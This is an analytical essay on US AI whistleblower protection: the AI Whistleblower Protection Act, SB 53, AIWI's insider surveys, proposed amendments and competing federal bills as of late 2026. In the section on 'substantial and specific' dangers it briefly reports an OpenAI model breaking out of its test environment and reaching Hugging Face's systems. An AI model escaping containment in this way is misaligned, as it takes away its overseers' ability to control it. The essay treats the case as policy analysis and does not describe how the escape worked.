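A manager who wants to punish a whistleblower can usually find another reason to give, and sometimes that reason is real. The AWPA would use the same two-step test as SB 53. The employee first has to show only that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it wasn't the main one. The burden of proof then shifts to the company.

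Koch and his co-authors want to make the first step easier. If a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, the law would presume that it did so because of the disclosure, unless the company rebutted this. They borrowed the rule from California's SB 497. Their draft doesn't specify how much evidence a company would need to rebut the presumption, though a lot would depend on that. A company could also wait until day 91, when the employee would have to fall back on the ordinary test.

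A dismissal at OpenAI illustrates what the rule might change. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's “Adult Mode”* that the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, and she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI says it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

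Sayidali, Ganz and Koch present this as part of a pattern of silencing, but say that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, so the case is weak evidence of a pattern.

If she had sued under the AWPA with the 90-day rule, she would first have had to show that her objections were a protected disclosure. A disagreement about a lawful product might not qualify unless she reasonably believed that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to the public. If it did qualify, the timing would probably trigger the presumption, and OpenAI would have to produce its evidence of discrimination and explain how it reached its decision. She could still lose, and should if OpenAI's account is true. The main gain is that a court would see evidence the public hasn't.

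### Doubt

Koch also thinks many insiders stay quiet because they don't know whether a problem is serious or who could help. AIWI surveyed staff at frontier AI companies about this, and in August 2025 he gave some early results:

- About half had low confidence in their ability to judge risks.
- All of them doubted that the government would understand their concern or act on it.
- Over 90% didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
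- 55% didn't know about internal whistleblowing policies that their companies said existed, or where to find them.

AIWI first circulated a separate survey link for each company through its network, then publicly called for responses, and collected no names. Koch didn't give the number of respondents with these figures, though when comparing junior with senior staff he mentioned that the sample might be limited. Wilson and colleagues promised a full analysis "in the coming months" in June 2025, but it doesn't seem to have appeared.

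AIWI has since developed another survey with Coventry University, for employees of six companies. AIWI plans to screen out impostors partly by asking about details only an insider would know, and to publish a report.

The percentages in the first survey are hard to use without a sample size, because "all" could mean 10 people. If a tenth of all insiders disagreed, even a random sample of 20 would be unanimous about one time in eight, and this sample wasn't random. People in AIWI's network may worry about safety more than their colleagues do, which could exaggerate the distrust of government. But they should also be more likely than most to have heard of a whistleblower organisation, so awareness among other staff may be even lower. The most frightened employees may not have answered. The answers about government also predate SB 53 and the EU AI Office's reporting channel.

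The survey can still show that some insiders have these doubts, and its written answers are better evidence of this than its percentages. One respondent expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for companies to publish their policies, reports a former insider's claim that managers were automatically told who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If true, this would give employees a good reason to avoid the training.

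Distrust of internal channels is sometimes justified. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also be responsible for the company's response to a complaint.

### Which deterrents can a statute remove?

A statute can help most with contracts and equity, because companies put those terms in writing and a court can read them. It can also reduce some of the ignorance. Ganz and Koch want companies to give staff clear notice of their rights, such as an annual letter that each employee must acknowledge. They also want agencies that receive reports to have access to AI experts, though hiring those experts is harder than requiring them by law.

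A statute can protect a researcher whose report is honestly mistaken, as long as someone with similar expertise could reasonably have believed it. This should help people who are fairly sure of what they have seen but afraid of being wrong. It will do less for the senior safety specialist who told AIWI how hard it is to judge severity at all, because a statute can't help a researcher work out whether a strange result is dangerous.

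Subtle retaliation is probably the hardest kind for the law to address. The AWPA would ban any form of discrimination against a whistleblower, including a bad performance review given in retaliation. But an employee whose colleagues stop confiding in them, or who can't find another job in a small industry, may have no evidence to show a court.

### Those who spoke anyway

In 2026 several insiders warned the public about AI anyway. NE Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards work, resigned in February with a public letter about a world in danger from AI and other crises. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a post warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the post drew over 115 million views and that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have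 vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Current staff spoke up too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that employees worry more the more senior they are. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

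Some Anthropic employees have said publicly that the company's technology might kill everyone. They are clearly not too frightened to talk about risk, which counts against the broadest version of Koch's premise.

But they were giving opinions, which is much safer than revealing what happened inside the company. Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing secrets about what AI leaders believe. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about AI, so it may not much mind when its staff sound worried. An engineer who wanted to report that a model had failed a particular test would still have to think about trade secrets, equity and perhaps a visa. Hubinger and Marks also hold senior positions, and signing a letter with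 1,300 others is safer than reporting something alone.

Some insiders do reveal facts, usually anonymously. AIWI has collected 16 anonymous disclosures, each made by anywhere from one person to more than 30. It credits them with effects including a change to an internal policy at Meta and a letter to AI companies from 44 state attorneys general. These cases suggest that the deterrents make speaking harder but don't always prevent it, although a list of disclosures can't show how many people stayed silent.

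Anonymity also offers only limited protection. AIWI reports that OpenAI tried to find the source of one leak by building a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and comparing them with published reporting. The AWPA as introduced would not protect a source who went straight to the press.

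## The law Koch asks for and how he argues for it

The AWPA would already give Koch most of what he wants in a law. He and his co-authors support the bill. In July 2026 they published a guide to good AI whistleblower law and then a list of amendments to the AWPA.

### What the bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employer could not punish someone for reporting:

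- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system

Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief in what they report. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so it would protect many people whom SB 53 leaves out. Whistleblowers could go to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not to the press.

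The bill also covers far more than frontier AI companies. It sets no minimum company size or computing threshold, and its definition of AI includes machine learning generally. A bank employee could use it to report lending software that breaks a federal discrimination law. This breadth means people don't have to work out whether the bill covers their employer, but the few dozen critical reports Koch has in mind could arrive among thousands of others.

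A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues count the long time limit for lawsuits among the bill's strengths. They read it as six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the key facts, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten. But a whistleblower must file the complaint before suing, and the bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which, as Wilson and colleagues note, gives employees only 90 days to file. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore lose the claim, and the July amendments don't fix this.

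### A failure "to appropriately respond"

The engineer who found that a model could help make a pathogen would be much better protected under this bill than under California law, but only if the engineer also reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately.

Gitau and colleagues want to delete that condition. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has it, that courts would need years to settle what it means, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. In the pathogen case, the company could say it had scheduled a fix for after the launch. They overstate the burden on whistleblowers when they say one would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, since the bill asks only for a reasonable belief in each. Still, an employee on one team may have little idea how the rest of the company is handling a problem.

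Read literally, the condition may also leave the engineer's first warning to a manager unprotected. At that point the company doesn't yet know about the problem, so it hasn't failed to respond to it.

A company could also argue that the engineer's report was just part of the job. Ganz and Koch warn in their guide that some states don't consistently protect "duty speech", meaning reports that are part of someone's normal work. Safety testers make such reports all the time. Neither the AWPA nor the amendments mention duty speech.

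There is a fair argument for applying the condition to external reports. Safety testing exists to find dangers, and a frontier AI company may find many in a new model and fix them before release. Without the condition, an employee could send each one to Congress while colleagues were still working on it. This argument doesn't apply to internal reports, so Congress could keep the condition only for reports that leave the company, much as New York expects most employees to give their employer a chance to act first.

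Even without the condition, the danger must be "substantial and specific". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect this to exclude highly speculative fears. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government before an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think the AWPA's standard is well suited to such cases, since courts haven't required a catastrophe to happen first. But the employee would have had a weaker case than the engineer with a test result, because a court might have found a prediction made before the escape too speculative.

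### Violations of state law

Most American law written specifically for AI comes from the states, but the AWPA protects only reports of federal violations. Gitau and colleagues would also cover violations of state AI law and let people report them to state regulators.

California employees already have state protection when they report a violation of California law. The amendment would give them stronger federal remedies and help colleagues in states with weaker laws. An opponent could object that the Labor Department would have to interpret differing state statutes. The amendment also poses a political problem because Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsors the House version of the AWPA, has led efforts to override state AI laws and may not want a federal statute that helps enforce them.

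This amendment would also provide some of the protection for reports of broken safety commitments that Koch and his co-authors had stopped asking for. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues wanted to protect employees who report that a company has broken a public safety commitment. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, similarly wanted to cover breaches of internal safety protocols, and pointed to OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. The July 2026 amendments contain no such provision. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so protecting reports of state-law violations would also cover some broken promises, the main subject of Koch's original worry about arms races.

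### Outside evaluators

Evaluators often test a frontier model under an unpaid partnership between their organisation and the developer. They might see that the developer reported its results selectively, or set up a test to understate what the model can do. Under the AWPA, a person's employer is whoever pays them for their work. The AWPA would therefore prohibit an evaluation group from firing a researcher for reporting a developer to the government, but it would not prohibit the developer from cutting off the researcher's access.

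More people may soon be in this position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The same gap would probably apply to auditors who work for a firm, because the developer pays the firm and not the individual auditor.

Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation with a written agreement that gives them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors. They also cite a law that protects employees of federal contractors. That law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, so it may already protect some staff at AI companies that sell to the government.

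The proposed wording is broad enough that Labenz, who first got access to GPT-4 as a customer, would probably have qualified if he had signed an agreement. The remedies also fit evaluators badly, because double back pay is worth nothing to someone the developer never paid, and reinstatement would mean ordering a company to let an evaluator back into its systems.

A developer could also object that it offers access voluntarily and will offer less if ending a partnership can lead to a lawsuit. This seems to be the best objection to the amendment, but it would be much weaker if the law required outside testing.

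### Fines and prison

The AWPA would make a company compensate whistleblowers it retaliates against but would not fine it. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, because a rich company can treat a payout to one employee as a cost of doing business. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation.

An opponent would probably cite a conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion, which could be fined up to $4 billion over one vindictive performance review, even if most of its business had nothing to do with AI. The draft gives no criteria for setting a smaller fine. It leaves the amount to the Secretary of Labor, a political appointee who might treat a favoured company more leniently than others.

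Ganz and Koch would ideally like the money to go to the harmed employee, though the draft amendment doesn't say who would receive it. With a ceiling this high, paying the employee would tempt people to present ordinary dismissals as retaliation.

The amendments would also allow prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate, of up to one year, or up to five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. The law exists mainly to protect such reports, so the five-year maximum would often apply. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and want the threat mainly as a deterrent. The threat might also deter managers from disciplining anyone who had ever raised a concern.

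A more modest amendment might help whistleblowers more. It would let the government ask a court to keep them in their jobs during the case if there was reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. That would cost the company a salary, and the employee would have an income during a case that could take years.

### Should the law protect going public?

On July 2, 2026, Ganz and Koch advised American legislators against protecting disclosures to the public. They acknowledged that international best practice protects these disclosures when the danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody has dealt with persistent wrongdoing. But they said such protection was "unprecedented in the US, so we would not recommend it."

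On July 15 they and two co-authors proposed it as an amendment to the AWPA. An employee could go public if any one of these conditions held:

- They had already reported the problem internally or to the government, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- They reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believed that other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

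Classified information would stay outside the protection.

Gitau and colleagues argue that without protection for going public, an employee whose reports lead to no action must keep quiet or lose all protection. They add that AI developers themselves call the technology unprecedented and high-risk, and that letting employees alert the public is less burdensome than detailed rules on risk management. They still describe the idea as unprecedented in the US, so their recommendation changed within 13 days although the facts had not. They don't explain the change. The guide may aim at what any legislature could pass, whereas the AWPA already has support in both parties and could lose some of it over a controversial addition.

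The claim about precedent is also too strong. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on some flights. He relied on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which is also the source of the AWPA's danger standard. The older act covers only federal employees, so the proposal would still be a large step for private companies.

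The third condition may be too easy to meet. In AIWI's own survey, every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concern or act on it. If that belief is reasonable, almost any insider could skip the official channels and go straight to a journalist, although Gitau and colleagues say they want those channels to remain the default. The first two conditions are easier to defend. But even under those, the pathogen engineer would have to warn people without explaining how to make the pathogen, and the draft does nothing to prevent the engineer from revealing that information unless it is classified.

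### The case for lawmakers

When Koch and his co-authors address Congress, they start with the information that AI companies have and officials lack. Wilson and colleagues describe this gap, then list industries whose employees already have their own whistleblower laws, including aviation, nuclear power, mining and food. Luskin dates the nuclear law to 1978 and the aviation law to 2000. As a warning, Sayidali and colleagues cite finance, where Congress acted only after Enron collapsed and again after the 2008 crisis.

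The precedents show that Congress can pass such a law, but they reveal less about how well it would work. AI companies, unlike airlines, have no specialist regulator that can investigate a report and impose sanctions. Even with that regulator, ten more Boeing employees came forward only after two whistleblowers had died, which Wilson and colleagues take as a sign that the aviation law protects people too weakly. They also tell Congress that whistleblowing speeds up detection more than external monitoring does, although in ACFE's fraud data automated monitoring was faster than tips.

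Lawmakers also hear that whistleblower protection places little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that a company can comply with the AWPA by not retaliating against whistleblowers, without delaying a product or following a prescribed safety procedure. They say this may explain why some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation liked the whistleblower provisions in SB 53.

That description fits the bill as introduced better than the law Koch now wants. In their guide, Koch and Ganz propose requiring every AI company to run an anonymous reporting channel, update each whistleblower monthly and brief directors quarterly. They also insist on an agency with the power to act, so whistleblowing can't really replace regulation.

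Companies worry that employees will give away trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of danger often isn't a trade secret, and that when it is, employees can report it to officials rather than competitors. They also know of few whistleblowers who have harmed a company by revealing its secrets. They cite a rule on hazardous chemicals as a precedent for sharing secrets safely, but wrongly describe it as a rule for nuclear facilities.

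Their answer is fairly convincing for confidential reports to a regulator. It is weaker for reports to any member of Congress, who may repeat them in public, and weaker still if the law also protects some public disclosures. In June 2025 Koch and his co-authors assured Congress that public disclosure of trade secrets would remain prohibited.

The bill may also protect employees less than its supporters think. It covers only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected lawbreaking. If the pathogen engineer gave an agency details of the model's training, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Wilson and colleagues wanted to extend the immunity to reports of serious danger, but the July amendments do not include this change.

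Wilson and colleagues accept that some whistleblowers will raise false alarms in good faith, and think preventing a catastrophe is worth it. A mistaken confidential report takes up some of an official's time and means the company has to explain itself. The harm would be much greater if an agency blocked a model because of the report, so the trade-off depends on whether the agency can tell a real danger from a false one.

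### The case for companies

Wilson and colleagues make a friendlier argument to companies, that internal reporting lets them correct a problem before it becomes a scandal. In AIWI's press release *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), Koch says that "everyone wins" when companies publish their policies, because public feedback improves the policies and makes employees more satisfied and innovative. As evidence, he cites a shareholder campaign for better whistleblowing at Google, which shows that some investors want it but not that it makes employees happier.

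AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign on July 30, 2025, with the support of more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The campaign asks companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies, then evidence of how well their whistleblowing systems work. OpenAI was the only frontier AI company that had published its policy, and it did so after the scandal over its non-disparagement agreements.

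OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026. The new version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to a report in The Information quoted in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*. It clarified that the compliance team handles reports, set out protections in particular countries and linked to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. SB 53 took effect the same month, so the campaign may not have been the only cause. Ganz and Koch would still prefer a channel that answers to the board. The changes also belong to the first level. Second-level information, such as how many people had used the channel and what happened to them, would be more useful to an employee deciding whether to trust it.

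Legal protection might lead companies to tell their employees less. If anyone who sees a dangerous test result can take it to Congress, a nervous executive may restrict who sees the results or discourage people from writing them down. This objection deserves more attention than Koch's written case gives it. Restricting information would slow a company's research, and companies already have reasons to do it, such as fear of theft. But even a modest increase in secrecy could do harm, because employees who know less will raise more false alarms, as Labenz did. Good internal reporting channels are probably the best answer, since a company that deals with a warning early has less reason to fear an external report.

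### The case for the public

In their article for general readers, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch begin with how Kokotajlo risked his equity, then turn to the safety executive whom OpenAI fired. These stories are easier to grasp than information asymmetry, but Kokotajlo's doesn't match the bill very well, because he wanted to speak publicly.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Koch also presents whistleblowing to the public as a backstop to other oversight. This argument is more modest and more plausible than the pitch to lawmakers. It assumes that other oversight exists, whereas the pitch also includes the claim that whistleblowing could spare companies some of it.

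### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The AWPA has made little progress. In June 2026 it was still in its first Senate committee, according to *S. 1792*, LegisLetter's bill tracker. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote, but an amendment becomes law only if the bill's final text includes it.

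The same month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office spoke of "federalizing" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft might have given employees a federal right to report violations while overriding some of the state rules they could have reported companies for breaking.

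A coalition of whistleblower groups had warned against such a bargain six months earlier, in a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published. The coalition strongly supported the AWPA but said Congress must never trade whistleblower protection for pre-emption, the legal term for overriding state law. The AWPA contains no pre-emption clause.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state laws immediately, with no end date. The bill may have left out the draft's whistleblower protections because it kept only the parts that Capitol Releases describes as "Commerce-focused".

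By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two more proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their summary doesn't mention whistleblower provisions, but the proposals may still include them.

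A regulator with AI expertise would fill the largest gap in the AWPA. The bill lets people report to "the appropriate regulatory official" but doesn't create one, and an ordinary law enforcement agency might not know what to do with the pathogen engineer's test results. Ganz and Koch also want deadlines like the EU's, under which agencies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive answer within three months. Their amendments to the AWPA don't include these deadlines or require AI expertise.

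The choice of bill would also affect evaluators' whistleblower protection. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, and the Whistleblower Protection Act would already cover them as federal employees. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations, whose staff would need something like the amendment Gitau and colleagues propose.

Congress has very little time left to pass the protections, because its current term ends at the start of January 2027 and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. If the protections don't pass by then, on their own or as part of another bill, their supporters will have to reintroduce the AWPA and start over in committee.
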